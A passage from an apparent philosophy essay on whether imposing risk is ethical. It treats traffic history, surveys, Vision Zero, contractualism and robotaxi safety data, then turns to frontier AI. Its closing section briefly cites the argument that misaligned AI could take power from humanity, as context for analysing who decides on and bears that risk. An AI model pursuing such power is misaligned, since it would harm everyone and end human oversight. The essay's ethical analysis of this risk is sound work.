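Compensation cannot make up for a death, but perhaps it doesn't have to if the victim accepted the risk beforehand. People often say that society has accepted road deaths in exchange for mobility, but "accepted" can mean several things. A woman who buys a car and drives it to work has chosen to take part in traffic. A man who has walked beside a dangerous road for thirty years, because it is the only way to the shops, has put up with the traffic. A town that votes on its speed limits, and lets pedestrians vote too, has authorised its traffic, meaning that it has approved it through a procedure in which the people exposed have a say.

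Fletcher's idea of waiver depends on taking part, so it can't cover people who don't drive. Hansson's version doesn't require anyone to accept the risk, as long as the system is fair and each person gains from it. But someone has to judge whether each person gains, and the obvious evidence is what people accept. Putting up with a danger is poor evidence, because people also put up with unfair treatment, such as from a bad landlord. Authorisation is better evidence, and it gives non-drivers a say without giving any of them a veto. Defenders of the reciprocity argument can therefore do without acceptance if they can show that the terms are fair to everybody. Otherwise they need authorisation, and fairness is difficult to show for children and blind people, who can't drive.

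### The fight over American streets

In 1920 a Milwaukee schoolteacher, Bessie Buckley, wrote to her newspaper to ask whether streets were "for commercial and pleasure traffic alone". Norton (2007) uses her letter in *Street Rivals* to show that the question was still open. Most people in American cities saw the street as a public space for anyone, including children at play, who did not endanger or obstruct others. In 1910 even many motorists would have agreed that a driver who went faster than horse traffic was solely to blame for any harm that followed.

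Traffic probably killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the decade before. According to *The Modern Moloch*, from the radio programme 99% Invisible, about three quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians, and half of these pedestrians were under 16. Parents put up public monuments to their dead children, and safety parades had floats with cars made up as demons. An article from the University of Virginia quotes a St. Louis newspaper of 1923, which called it "the perjury of a murderer" when a driver who had killed a child claimed the accident was unavoidable.

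Judges mostly sided with people on foot. In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, Norton quotes a New York traffic judge who said in 1923 that nobody had "any inherent right to run an automobile at all". Driving was a privilege that the state could limit or withdraw.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public accepted the danger from the start. But people usually demanded slower cars, and the evidence doesn't show that most wanted to get rid of cars altogether. In a survey of police chiefs published in 1926, 318 wanted their cities to require governors, devices that limit a car's speed, and 161 were against.

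### The Cincinnati vote

In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring cars to have governors that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Voters then rejected it by 92,427 to 14,012, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati’s Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*, so the law received only a third as many votes as signatures.

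Supporters spent $1,392.66 on the campaign, all of it from a manufacturer named Walter Pentlarge, whose car had hit a four-year-old boy in 1915. Opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors and had the support of the Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council. They warned that visitors would stay away from the city, and pointed out that a governor would not slow a car coasting downhill in neutral.

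The vote comes closer to authorisation than any other event in this history. Adult pedestrians could vote, and the law lost by more than six to one, too wide a margin for advertising alone to explain. The Cincinnati result is awkward for Norton's claim that the rise of the car was not "the choice of a democratic majority". But the voters rejected only one device, in one city. They did not vote on whether cars should have priority over pedestrians, and the children whom cars were killing could not vote.

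### How crossing the street became jaywalking

The vote frightened the car industry and its allies, who called themselves "motordom". Norton argues that the vote, more than anything else, convinced them they had to change people's ideas of what a street was for.

Car clubs and safety campaigners used the word "jaywalker" for people who crossed the road where they pleased, as nearly everyone did. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Pedestrians had first used the word for each other, for getting in the way on the pavement. In Grand Rapids in 1921, Boy Scouts handed out cards telling offenders that they were jaywalking. In a New York safety parade, a slow Model T repeatedly hit a clown playing a jaywalker. Many people resented the campaign, and one Michigan couple deliberately collected about 15 of the Scouts' cards.

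The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, a trade body, also offered newspapers a free accident service. Reporters filled in the chamber's forms, and it sent back statistics on who was to blame. Before the first forms had come in, George Graham, who proposed the scheme, announced that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault. Norton searched five large newspapers and found more uses of "jaywalker" and related words in 1924 than in all the years up to 1922.

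Los Angeles turned the new idea into law. A commission dominated by car interests hired a young researcher, Miller McClintock, to draft a traffic code. The city council passed it, and it took effect in January 1925. Downtown pedestrians had to keep to crosswalks and obey signals. Police blew whistles at those who didn't, so that passers-by would laugh at them. Where there was no signal, a pedestrian could legally stop cars by raising a hand, but the *Los Angeles Times* noted that no pedestrian believed the cars would stop. Cities across the country copied the code.

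An elected council approved these rules, which gave them formal authorisation. But people who step back onto the kerb because they fear ridicule or being hit by a car are putting up with the new arrangement rather than agreeing to it. Other historians give the public a larger role. Norton cites Scott Bottles, who concluded from the history of Los Angeles that "the public decided" in favour of the car. The organiser of the Los Angeles campaign also said that pedestrian control was not especially hard to sell to a "motor-minded" population.

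The history undermines the claim that today's rules of the road come from a bargain that pedestrians freely made, but it doesn't settle whether the rules are fair now. Rules adopted under unfair pressure may still benefit everyone. And even if all the pedestrians of 1925 had agreed to the rules, they could not have agreed on behalf of anyone alive today.

### A double standard for cars?

Present-day tolerance of traffic would be better evidence of acceptance if people judged cars as they judge other dangers. In *Motonormativity*, Walker, Tapp and Davis tested whether they do, using a YouGov survey of 2,157 UK adults in October 2016. They wrote five statements about driving, then changed a word or two in each to make it about something else. YouGov randomly assigned 1,053 people to the driving versions and 1,104 to the others.

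| Driving version | Other version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People shouldn't drive in crowded areas where others must breathe the fumes | The same about smoking | 17% agreed about driving, 75% about smoking |
| Risk is natural in driving, and drivers must accept possible serious injury | The same about working | Men: 65% agreed about driving, 38% about working. Women: 55% and 25% |
| If someone steals a car left in the street, the owner is to blame and the police needn't act | The same about belongings | People were much readier to want police action over a car |
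| People won't drive less, so society must accept the consequences | The same about drinking alcohol | A smaller but significant difference |
| A delivery driver may bend some safety rules to keep a business profitable | The same about a chef | No significant difference |

Walker and colleagues call the pattern motonormativity, a shared and largely unconscious assumption that people do and must travel by car. They argue that both versions of a statement rest on the same principle, so anyone who applied it consistently would answer both alike. They infer from the differing answers that people suspend their usual standards when they think about driving.

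That doesn't follow if the two versions differ in some way that matters. A smoker can walk round the corner with almost no inconvenience to anyone, whereas an end to driving in crowded areas would also stop buses and keep plumbers from driving to jobs. Someone could therefore weigh harms and benefits the same way in both cases and still reach different answers. Reciprocity may also explain part of the gap. About 70 per cent of the respondents drove at least once a month, so most of them produced fumes as well as breathing them, and far fewer British adults smoke. The statement about risk is also only about drivers accepting injury, so a person can agree with it without thinking that a child on the pavement has accepted anything.

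Walker and colleagues admit that they picked questions likely to show a difference, but argue that such questions could only have revealed a bias that already existed. This is a decent answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but it doesn't show that the paired situations are alike. The best-matched pair is probably the delivery driver and the chef, who both endanger the public for profit, and the double standard did not appear in that pair. Walker and colleagues suggest that people excuse ordinary driving because they do it themselves, and judge professionals more strictly.

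Bias is still plausibly part of the explanation, because non-drivers mostly answered as drivers did. The fumes question was one of two exceptions, but only 31 per cent of non-drivers agreed that people shouldn't drive in crowded areas, compared with 18 per cent of drivers.

Walker and te Brömmelstroet (2025) report in *Why do cars get a free ride?* that other researchers soon found the same pattern again in Britain and the United States. In their own study, each of 2,035 people in those two countries and the Netherlands rated both versions of every statement on a seven-point scale. People objected more to smoking in crowded areas than to driving there, by 1.8 points in the Netherlands, 2.3 in Britain and 2.4 in the United States. The Dutch also scored lower on an overall measure of bias. Walker and te Brömmelstroet take this as a sign that people's surroundings shape their judgement. But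 it is easier to get around without a car in the Netherlands, so restrictions on driving would inconvenience people less, and even an unbiased person there should be more willing to support such restrictions.

The overall measure is also weak. Its Cronbach's alpha, an index of how consistently people answer a set of related questions, was 0.28, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Two of the five pairs showed the opposite of what the theory predicts. People were less fatalistic about traffic deaths than about deaths from disease, and they disliked taxing non-drivers to help drivers more than taxing non-cyclists to help cyclists. The participants came from a paid online panel and were not representative of their countries.

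In the study, 66 per cent of the Americans thought they supported travel without a car more than other people in their area did, and only 8 per cent thought they supported it less. Some no doubt overestimated their own support. But if people keep quiet because they wrongly believe they are in a minority, the lack of protest about traffic is a poor guide to how many of them accept it.

### Vision Zero

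In 1997 the Swedish parliament voted unanimously for Vision Zero, a policy holding that the benefits of road traffic do not justify deaths. Its long-term goal is that nobody should die or be seriously injured on the roads.

In *Vision Zero*, Tingvall recalls how the policy began. In January 1995, just after he became director of traffic safety at the national road administration, the infrastructure minister asked him what Sweden's long-term target for road deaths should be. He said zero. That evening his boss said he did not expect a safety director who talked like that to last long.

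Tingvall's argument starts from the workplace, where an employer may not risk workers' lives to make the business more efficient. Similarly, people may risk their own lives on the road, but road designers may not risk other people's lives for faster journeys. Since everyone makes mistakes, designers should make sure that a mistake doesn't kill anyone. Tingvall's team proposed a limit of 30 km/h wherever cars mix with pedestrians, and 70 km/h on roads with no barrier between the two directions. They also wanted roundabouts, because a Swedish researcher had found that replacing an ordinary junction with one cut a car occupant's risk of death by more than 90 per cent, though it did little to reduce minor injuries.

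Supporters of Vision Zero would allow driving to continue, but they don't consider the current number of deaths acceptable. They treat each compromise between safety and mobility as temporary, to be replaced as soon as something safer is available. By contrast, a literal ban on trading lives for mobility would close the roads immediately, even if everyone shared the danger equally.

The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik objected in 1999 that unlimited spending on road safety would leave less money to prevent other deaths, so total mortality could rise. This is a strong objection to giving road safety absolute priority. It is weaker against lower speed limits, which make journeys longer but need little public money.

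Other critics appeal to choice. In 2005, Beate Elvebakk compared driving with skiing and swimming, which also kill people who knew the risks, and Richard Allsop wrote that year that "living is much more than just keeping safe". Both points apply better to a motorcyclist on an empty road than to a woman walking to the shops. The complaint that Vision Zero is paternalistic has the same weakness, because speed limits and devices that stop drunk people from starting their cars protect others as well as the driver.

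The policy can also burden people who have little say in it. In 2017, New York police enforcing the city's version seized more than 900 electric bicycles from immigrant delivery workers. The bicycles caused few injuries, and the city had not consulted the riders.

In *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level* (2021), Tingvall and Lie criticize how authorities decide what risk people accept. In aviation, medicine and the workplace, authorities set an acceptable level of risk in advance because the people exposed are passive. On the roads, they have tended to treat users as active participants who accept whatever the current risk is. Tingvall and Lie think that road users are mostly passive too, and that the standards used elsewhere would require roads 100 to 1,000 times safer, which in Great Britain would mean between 2 and 15 deaths a year. One could argue that drivers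 may fairly face a higher risk than plane passengers because they control their cars, but this argument doesn't extend to pedestrians, who have no such control.

### Calabresi's deity

Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010) reprints a passage from 1985 in which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi describes a question he put to new law students. An evil deity offers the country any gift that would make life more pleasant, except one that saves lives. In return, he will choose a thousand young men and women at random each year to die horribly. Almost all the students refused. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the car, which killed about 55,000 Americans a year.

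Calabresi's deity differs from traffic in that it kills on purpose and takes only the young, while everyone enjoys its gift. Cars kill by accident, and they also save lives by getting people to hospital, although Calabresi later changed the example so that the gift saves lives too.

Suppose, though, that the deity chose his victims from the whole population. In a country of 240 million, each person would face a 1 in 240,000 chance of death a year. The method used for the town of 1,001 drivers puts the loss at about fifteen seconds of expected life a day for someone with forty years left. Nearly any worthwhile gift would outweigh that loss, and everybody would bear the same risk. The deal would therefore easily pass the tests of balance and net advantage, but many of the students would probably still refuse it. Either they would be mistaken, or those tests leave out something that matters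 when people knowingly agree to a practice that will kill some of them.

A person could consistently refuse the deity's deal and still keep their car. Americans in 1985 lived in towns built around cars, so giving them up would have been far harder than never having had them. That dependence is a good reason to keep driving, but it doesn't show that anyone would have agreed to the deal at the start. Nihlén Fahlquist adds that people in industrialised countries are so used to traffic that they see it almost as part of nature and overlook other ways to arrange it.

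If someone proposed cars today, a town could allow them on condition that they went slowly, whereas the deity's gift had to be accepted or refused whole. Cincinnati's voters rejected a similar condition in 1923, a year in which cars killed 103 people in their city.

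## Which features of traffic carry the argument?

If people are right to refuse the deity's gift, balanced risks and a net gain do not fully explain why driving is permissible. Traffic has at least eight features that might help to explain it:

1. Most of the people whom drivers endanger also drive.
2. The risks that people impose and bear are similar in size.
3. The benefits reach the people exposed.
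4. Accidents are many, small and separate.
5. Governments and researchers measure the risk.
6. People can reduce their own exposure, for example by taking a quieter street.
7. Rules bind drivers, and insurance pays for much of the harm.
8. The public can change the practice, for example by lowering a speed limit.

Real roads have most of these features at once, to varying degrees, so it is hard to tell which ones the argument depends on. In the imaginary town, we can change one feature and keep the others mostly the same.

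### Only the rich drive

In the original town, all 1,001 residents drive, and each bears a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. Suppose only the richest 100 keep their cars. The risk to each of the 901 people who now walk falls to 1 in 100,000 a year. Someone with forty years left to live then loses about 35 seconds of expected life a day, down from nearly six minutes.

The walkers nevertheless have a stronger complaint than before. If the rich drive only for pleasure, the walkers get nothing in return for the 35 seconds they lose, whereas they used to get the use of a car in return for losing six minutes.

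If the hundred drivers were instead doctors, plumbers and grocers on their way to customers, they would impose the same risks, and the walkers would still impose none in return. But a woman whose doctor can reach her in five minutes probably gains more than 35 seconds a day. She may think her share of the benefits is too small, but she can't say the drivers endanger her for nothing. This suggests the argument doesn't require the exposed people to drive, as long as they benefit in some other way.

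Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, reaches a similar conclusion about the narrower question of when someone who injures another person must pay compensation. Slavny looks for a moral basis for Fletcher's principle in fairness, causation and standing, and finds none compelling. Slavny then argues from cases that two other considerations override nonreciprocity: how far either party could have avoided the risk, and how the benefits of the activity are distributed.

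The hundred drivers illustrate the point about benefits. A lane that quarry lorries use all day can illustrate avoidability. One man lives on the lane, and another comes at weekends to photograph the lorries. Both face the same risk per hour, but if a lorry hits them, the resident seems to have the better claim. Reciprocity can't explain this difference, because neither man endangers the lorries. The quarry's ability to avoid the risk also matters. If it could have fenced off the lane for the price of a tank of diesel, both men would have stronger claims.

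Although a reason to make someone pay is not always a reason to stop them, these two considerations seem relevant to permission as well as payment, since a quarry that won't build a cheap fence acts wrongly even before anyone gets hurt.

### Can anyone compare the risks?

Hurd doubts that it makes sense to compare how much risk people impose on each other. To find out whether a man with a pit bull endangers his neighbour more than she endangers him, a court would have to add up everything either might do to the other. For example, her tractor could roll, her pond could flood, or her child could throw a boomerang.

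The court would also have to decide which risks are of the same kind, a difficulty that Fletcher saw. Hurd imagines one neighbour who keeps an ocelot, a wildcat that pounces from high places, and another who hangs heavy safes over the pavement. Both create "risks from above", as do golfers and people who keep pigeons. She sees no principled reason to prefer that description to a narrower one.

This is a serious problem for a theory of all accidents, but less so for traffic. Deaths caused by cars and by bicycles can be compared directly, and the police record which vehicle was responsible. We can therefore see that cars kill far more people than bicycles without deciding whether the two pose the same kind of risk. But counting deaths has a drawback. A contract killer with poor aim might impose no more risk over a lifetime than a careful driver who covers a great many miles, so something other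 than the amount of risk, presumably his purpose, has to rule him out.

Hurd next objects that risks are not real features of the world. If physical events are determined, each crash has a probability of one or zero, and an estimate of risk only summarises somebody's evidence. She asks whose evidence should count. There may be no good answer for a single collision, but for the rules of the road the obvious candidates are the people who set the rules, using the best figures available.

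She also argues that a person who never learns of a risk and never suffers harm from it has lost nothing. On her view, a driver who takes such a risk has not wronged anybody, though he may be culpable and the criminal law may punish him. There are therefore still some risks that people may not impose, which is enough for the question of permission. Her argument is a stronger objection to Fletcher's idea that security from risk is itself a good, which people should hold in equal amounts.

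### One accident that kills the whole town

Now suppose all 1,001 residents drive again and their cars never hit anyone, but each trip has a tiny chance of setting off a disaster that kills the whole town, including the driver. If this happens once a century on average, each resident has a 1 in 100 chance of dying this way each year. Someone with forty years left would lose nearly ten hours of expected life a day, which is more than any car is worth.

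This isn't a fair test of whether accidents must be small, because the total risk is also a hundred times greater. To keep the total the same, the disaster must come once in 10,000 years on average. Each driver then imposes a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of death on each of the others, as in the original town, so pairwise balance, group balance and net advantage all give the same results.

But the deaths are spread over time very differently in the two towns. The ordinary town averages about ten road deaths a century, with between 5 and 16 in about 94 per cent of centuries. In the other town, nobody dies in 99 centuries out of 100, and everybody dies in the remaining one.

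Hansson explains why this difference matters for expected utility. Suppose a region can expect 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Yearly totals of this size usually vary by chance by only about 20, so compulsory seat belts will almost certainly save lives, and the number saved will be close to 100 a year. The average is dependable because there are so many accidents.

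An average is much less helpful for a single decision about a rare event. Hansson compares a 0.001 chance of killing fifty people with a 0.1 chance of killing one. The expected number of deaths is 0.05 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, but nobody can know in advance which choice will kill fewer people. Grouping many such decisions together can make the average dependable again. Hansson thinks this has a limit, because no other decisions would balance out a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life.

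Hansson makes this point against an argument for maximising expected utility, and he does not apply it to reciprocity. A risk of nuclear war could be perfectly reciprocal. But the point does affect the net advantage condition, which relies on an average of this sort. That average is dependable for a town with ordinary traffic but not for the town with the disaster.

Several other features of traffic depend on accidents being small and separate. Insurance is useless if an accident kills both the victims and the people who would have paid them. Voters can lower the speed limit after a disaster only if some of them survive it. The rate of rare disasters is also hard to measure. If the town can expect one disaster in 10,000 years, it has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a century safely, but if the rate is one in 1,000 years, the chance is still 90 per cent. Residents can therefore learn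 very little from a safe century about which rate is correct.

Small increases in harm can also be hard to measure. Hansson imagines three chemicals that each give cancer to an extra five people in every thousand exposed. The first causes an otherwise very rare liver cancer, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1 to 1.5 per cent, so the increase is visible but nobody can tell which patients it affected. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 per cent, an increase that can't be distinguished from random variation. Road crashes are like the liver cancer because we know whom they killed, while deaths from exhaust fumes are more like the other two cases.

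### Could each person accept the practice?

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposes a form of contractualism in which an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so many small complaints do not add up to a large one. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) gives the example of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Killing him would be wrong because his complaint is far stronger than any one of theirs.

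Whether the theory permits driving depends on what a person at risk can object to. On the *ex post* view, she can object to the full harm if someone in her position will foreseeably suffer it. Somebody will foreseeably die in traffic, and death is worse than having to walk, so this view seems to forbid driving. On the *ex ante* view, she can object only to the harm discounted by the probability that she will suffer it. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, prefers this view, partly because the *ex post* view would make the risks of most public policies hard to justify.

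James also distinguishes between drivers and regulators. The risk of killing someone on a trip to the shops may be too small for a careful driver to consider, but a regulator, who can see thousands of such trips, may have to act on it.

A case from Johann Frick helps explain why looking at prospects is appealing. A virus threatens a million children. One vaccine gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed. A second will certainly save 999,000 children but do nothing for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify. About the same number die either way. Compared with a third vaccine that saves every child but leaves each with a lasting injury, the first may be in every child's interest, but the 1,000 identified children have an overwhelming objection to the second.

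The town where everyone drives resembles the gamble. When only the rich drive, and do so for pleasure, the case is more like that of the doomed children, because everybody knows in advance who will get none of the benefit, although the non-drivers are much less badly off than the children.

However, the *ex ante* view can permit a risk even when some of the people exposed to it don't benefit. Endörfer discusses Rahul Kumar's case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path, and who loses an arm when debris falls from a plane. Ten million people live in such places, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of a similar injury, so about ten will be hurt. Kumar would permit the flights if airlines take due care and anyone hurt has a claim to compensation.

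If Kumar is right, people may sometimes impose a risk on someone who gets nothing from it. But Jeb's risk is tiny. The British non-driver who walks 200 miles a year has about a 7 in a million chance of being killed by traffic each year, or 560 in a million over eighty years, so there is much more risk to justify to her.

Endörfer also doubts that the *ex ante* view can explain why Jeb should receive full compensation. If losing an arm is as bad as losing $1 million, a one-in-a-million chance of losing it is as bad as losing $1. An airline could give every farmer a dollar in advance, and none could complain about his prospects, but Jeb would have only a dollar for his lost arm. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to avoid the problems of both views by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with. This seems closer to what most people want from the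 rules of the road, though it leaves open how much weight to give harms and risks.

### The robotaxi company

A driver who causes a crash may die in it, but the managers of a robotaxi company can endanger a whole city without being on the road themselves. The largest body of evidence on the size of that risk comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. Waymo also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury, regardless of fault.

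Figures for people outside the car are more relevant to external risk. In a journal paper covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists, with the same 82 per cent reduction for motorcyclists.

The company stands to benefit from these results, but independent research supports them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes per million miles than human drivers (1.28 against 4.06), according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo did not have the same advantage in Austin, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

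The cars also drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) notes, so the results may not carry over to country lanes. The evidence about deaths is weaker than the evidence about injuries. British drivers kill about 3 other people per billion miles driven, and at that rate human drivers would kill only about one other person in 271 million miles. American roads are deadlier, but the expected number would still be small.

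A lower rate per mile does not guarantee fewer crashes in total. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, even though the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor. If robotaxis injure pedestrians 92 per cent less often per mile, they would have to drive about twelve times as far as the cars they replace to injure as many.

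Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. The 92 per cent reduction is therefore closer to 84 per cent when measured per mile with a passenger. An empty robotaxi also imposes a less reciprocal risk than Fletcher's aircraft flying over houses, because a crash could kill the aircraft's pilot.

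Suppose such a company replaces every car in the imaginary town and cuts each resident's risk by 90 per cent, to 1 in 100,000 a year. The company now imposes nearly all the risk and bears none of it. But if the rides are as cheap and convenient as driving was, every resident is better off, and a blind man can now travel on his own. A resident seems to have no complaint about danger against the company that she did not have ten times as strongly against her neighbours when they drove.

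Residents still endanger one another through the taxis they call, so reciprocity has arguably survived. Suppose instead that the taxis only carry visitors between two other towns. The residents still face much less danger than they did from ordinary traffic, but they get nothing for it, so they have a complaint again. Lower risk can therefore make up for lost reciprocity when the people exposed share in the benefits, but when they don't, the risk would probably have to be closer to Jeb's.

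The company's lack of exposure does create a practical problem, because fear of a crash is one reason drivers take care. Inspections, liability and the threat of losing its permit have to give the company a similar reason. Its cars may also fail together because they may run the same faulty software, whereas large numbers of human drivers rarely make the same mistake at the same time. Hansson, Belin and Lundgren (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that criminals could hack into a vehicle and make it crash. If they could do this to a whole fleet, accidents would no longer be small and separate.

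Hansson and colleagues also warn that people may tolerate so few accidents from driverless vehicles that they delay systems that would greatly reduce the risk. If people are stricter with robotaxis because the company shares none of the danger, insisting on reciprocity could lead to more deaths.

### Does reciprocity matter in itself?

Suppose taxi drivers bear the same risk of death as the pedestrians they endanger, and then get airbags that protect them completely. They keep driving just as carefully, so the pedestrians' risk doesn't change. The risk is no longer reciprocal, but nobody is worse off. If reciprocity mattered in itself, there would be at least some reason to remove the airbags, even though this would kill drivers and help no one.

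Making the pedestrians safer too would certainly be good, and a defender could call it the right response, but it would have been just as good before the drivers had airbags.

A German survey offers some evidence that people care about reciprocity for its own sake. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,807 people to position a self-driving car between two other road users, knowing that moving it closer to one made a collision with that one more likely. When the two were a car with one occupant and a cyclist, participants gave the cyclist slightly more room, although they had read that any collision would kill everyone involved. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the lower risk cyclists impose on others could justify the extra room.

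The difference was small and not statistically significant in that comparison, though cyclists got significantly more room than a lone motorist when the car on the left held four or five people. The participants may also have had other reasons for giving cyclists more room. Drivers learn to give cyclists plenty of space, and it may be hard to forget how fragile a cyclist is, even when told that everyone will die. Still, if people want to reward those who endanger others less, a robotaxi company could program its cars to do so.

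The airbag case suggests that reciprocity matters mainly as a sign of two other things. When people impose similar risks on each other by doing the same thing, they probably get similar benefits, and they have a reason to keep the danger low. Reciprocity is not always a reliable sign, however. Two men who race each other through the streets impose equal risks on each other, but the race is not worth the danger. A delivery lorry endangers other road users far more than they endanger it, but it is worth having because it stocks the shops.

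### When a safer alternative arrives

Two careful drivers can also impose equal risks on each other when neither of them should be driving. Bhargava and Berkey think this will be true once self-driving cars are safer for other people and just as practical, at a comparable cost. Waymo's record suggests that its cars are already safer in most places where they run, but they are no use to someone who lives outside Waymo's service areas.

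The argument relies on a comparison with drunk driving. A drunk driver could have got home in a way that was much less dangerous to others, so he can't justify the extra risk by saying he needed to get home. Once a self-driving car is just as useful, a sober driver is in the same position. Bhargava and Berkey add that the state could then ban the sale of new ordinary cars, for reasons similar to those for compulsory vaccination.

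McCarthy's Sunday driver is a harder case because he drives for the pleasure of driving, which a robotaxi can't give him. Bhargava and Berkey count anything that sets back a person's interests as a cost, so the driver could say that a robotaxi does not come at a comparable cost for him. But that reply is weak if he could drive round a track instead, and it doesn't help someone who only wants to get to work.

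Reciprocity may eventually count against the remaining drivers. If most people in a town travel in much safer cars, anyone who still drives imposes far more risk per mile than her neighbours do. They may then have a complaint against her that nobody had twenty years earlier, even if her driving hasn't changed.

### Ranking the features

In the table below, a feature is essential if a practice as dangerous as traffic would be very hard to justify without it, and replaceable if something else can serve the same purpose. A helpful feature strengthens the argument but is not necessary to it.

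| Feature | Rank | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits reach the people exposed | Essential | Without benefits, people bear the danger purely for the sake of others. Only a risk as tiny as Jeb's might be justifiable on those terms. |
| Accidents are many, small and separate | Essential | After a disaster that kills everyone, nobody can compensate the victims or learn from the mistake. |
| The public can change the practice | Essential | A risk that is justified today may not be once there is a safer alternative. |
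| Rules bind drivers and losses are insured | Rules essential, insurance replaceable | Without rules, drivers could impose far more danger than the exchange allows. A tax-funded scheme could pay victims instead of insurers. |
| Governments and researchers measure the risk | Helpful | Measurement shows whether the benefits are worth the danger, but they may be worth it before anyone has checked. |
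| People can reduce their own exposure | Helpful | Taking a quieter street costs little. Keeping a child indoors costs a great deal, so it hardly weakens her complaint. |
| Most people exposed also drive | Replaceable | People can benefit from deliveries, doctors' visits and taxi rides without driving. |
| Risks imposed and borne are similar in size | Replaceable | A much lower risk from a robotaxi is better for a pedestrian than an equal exchange of higher ones. |

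How important measurement is compared with the other features of traffic depends on how severe accidents can be. A town that is unsure about cars can allow a few slow ones, count the injuries and then decide whether to allow more. It can start without good figures because its early mistakes will be small. If the first accident could kill everyone, the residents would need good evidence about the risk before anyone drove, and they could not get it by counting accidents.

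## Do AI developers and the public expose each other to comparable risks?

The gravest danger from frontier AI is an AI catastrophe, meaning an event caused by AI that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that companies may soon build machines far better than people at the skills needed to take power. Unless developers can align the machines' goals with human values, the machines may put those goals ahead of human welfare. People disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is, but we can compare who imposes the risk with who bears it without agreeing on a probability.

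The essential feature of traffic here is that its benefits reach the people exposed to its risks. It also matters, but is not essential, that most of those people drive and that the risks they impose on each other are similar in size.

### Who decides, who is exposed and who gains

Hermansson and Hansson devised a model for questions like this. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, explain that it sorts people into three roles: those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. The model includes seven questions about how these roles relate, such as whether the people exposed gain from the risk, how far they decide on it themselves, whether any of them are unable to take part in the decision, and whether the decision-maker gains from other people's exposure.

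One person can have several roles. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) adds a step for identifying ethically problematic combinations of roles.

In the town where everyone drives, each resident has all three roles. She decides when to drive, gains from driving, and is exposed to her neighbours' trips. With AI catastrophe, the roles come apart:

| Group | Do they decide? | Are they exposed? | What might they gain? |
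|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies | Yes | Yes | Money, influence and any benefits that reach everyone |
| Investors | Partly, by choosing what to fund | Yes | A return on their money |
| Users | Hardly, though they can stop paying | Yes | A useful product |
| Non-users | Only as voters, if at all | Yes | Better medicine or cheaper goods |
| People not yet born | No | Yes | Possibly a great deal |

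Frontier AI development exposes everybody to risk, but only a few people decide whether to take that risk, and they stand to gain from it. Drivers also gain from exposing others to danger, because they get home sooner, but other people have the same power over them. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand treat the combination of deciding and benefiting as a question of trust, because decision-makers who gain from others' exposure may lose credibility. For example, the head of an AI company who tells the public that a new model is safe has a large financial stake in that claim.

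People not yet born are the hardest group to fit into an exchange of risks. If a catastrophe removed human control, later generations would have to live with the result, though if it killed everyone, one could argue that people who were never born had lost nothing. Children exposed to traffic can expect to become drivers themselves, but people born after an AI catastrophe could not impose a matching risk on the developers who caused it, because they cannot endanger people in the past.

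### Fletcher's test

Fletcher's test is whether the victim suffered from a risk "greater in degree and different in order" from those she imposed on the injurer. Lior (2020) uses this test in *The AI Accident Network* to argue for strict liability when AI causes harm. In a 2019 talk, *Artificial Intelligence Liability, Nonreciprocal Risks and Network Theory*, Lior explained that a program can act much faster than a person and in many more places at once, so it may create a nonreciprocal risk even when its operator takes due care. Lior's examples include bots that spread fake news and algorithms that trade shares at high speed.

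Lior mentions an old criticism of Fletcher, that measuring nonreciprocal risk is arbitrary because the result depends so much on the analogy one picks. As a remedy, Lior proposes network theory, which represents people and programs as points and their dealings as lines between them. If a program has far more lines than any person, its level of activity is far higher.

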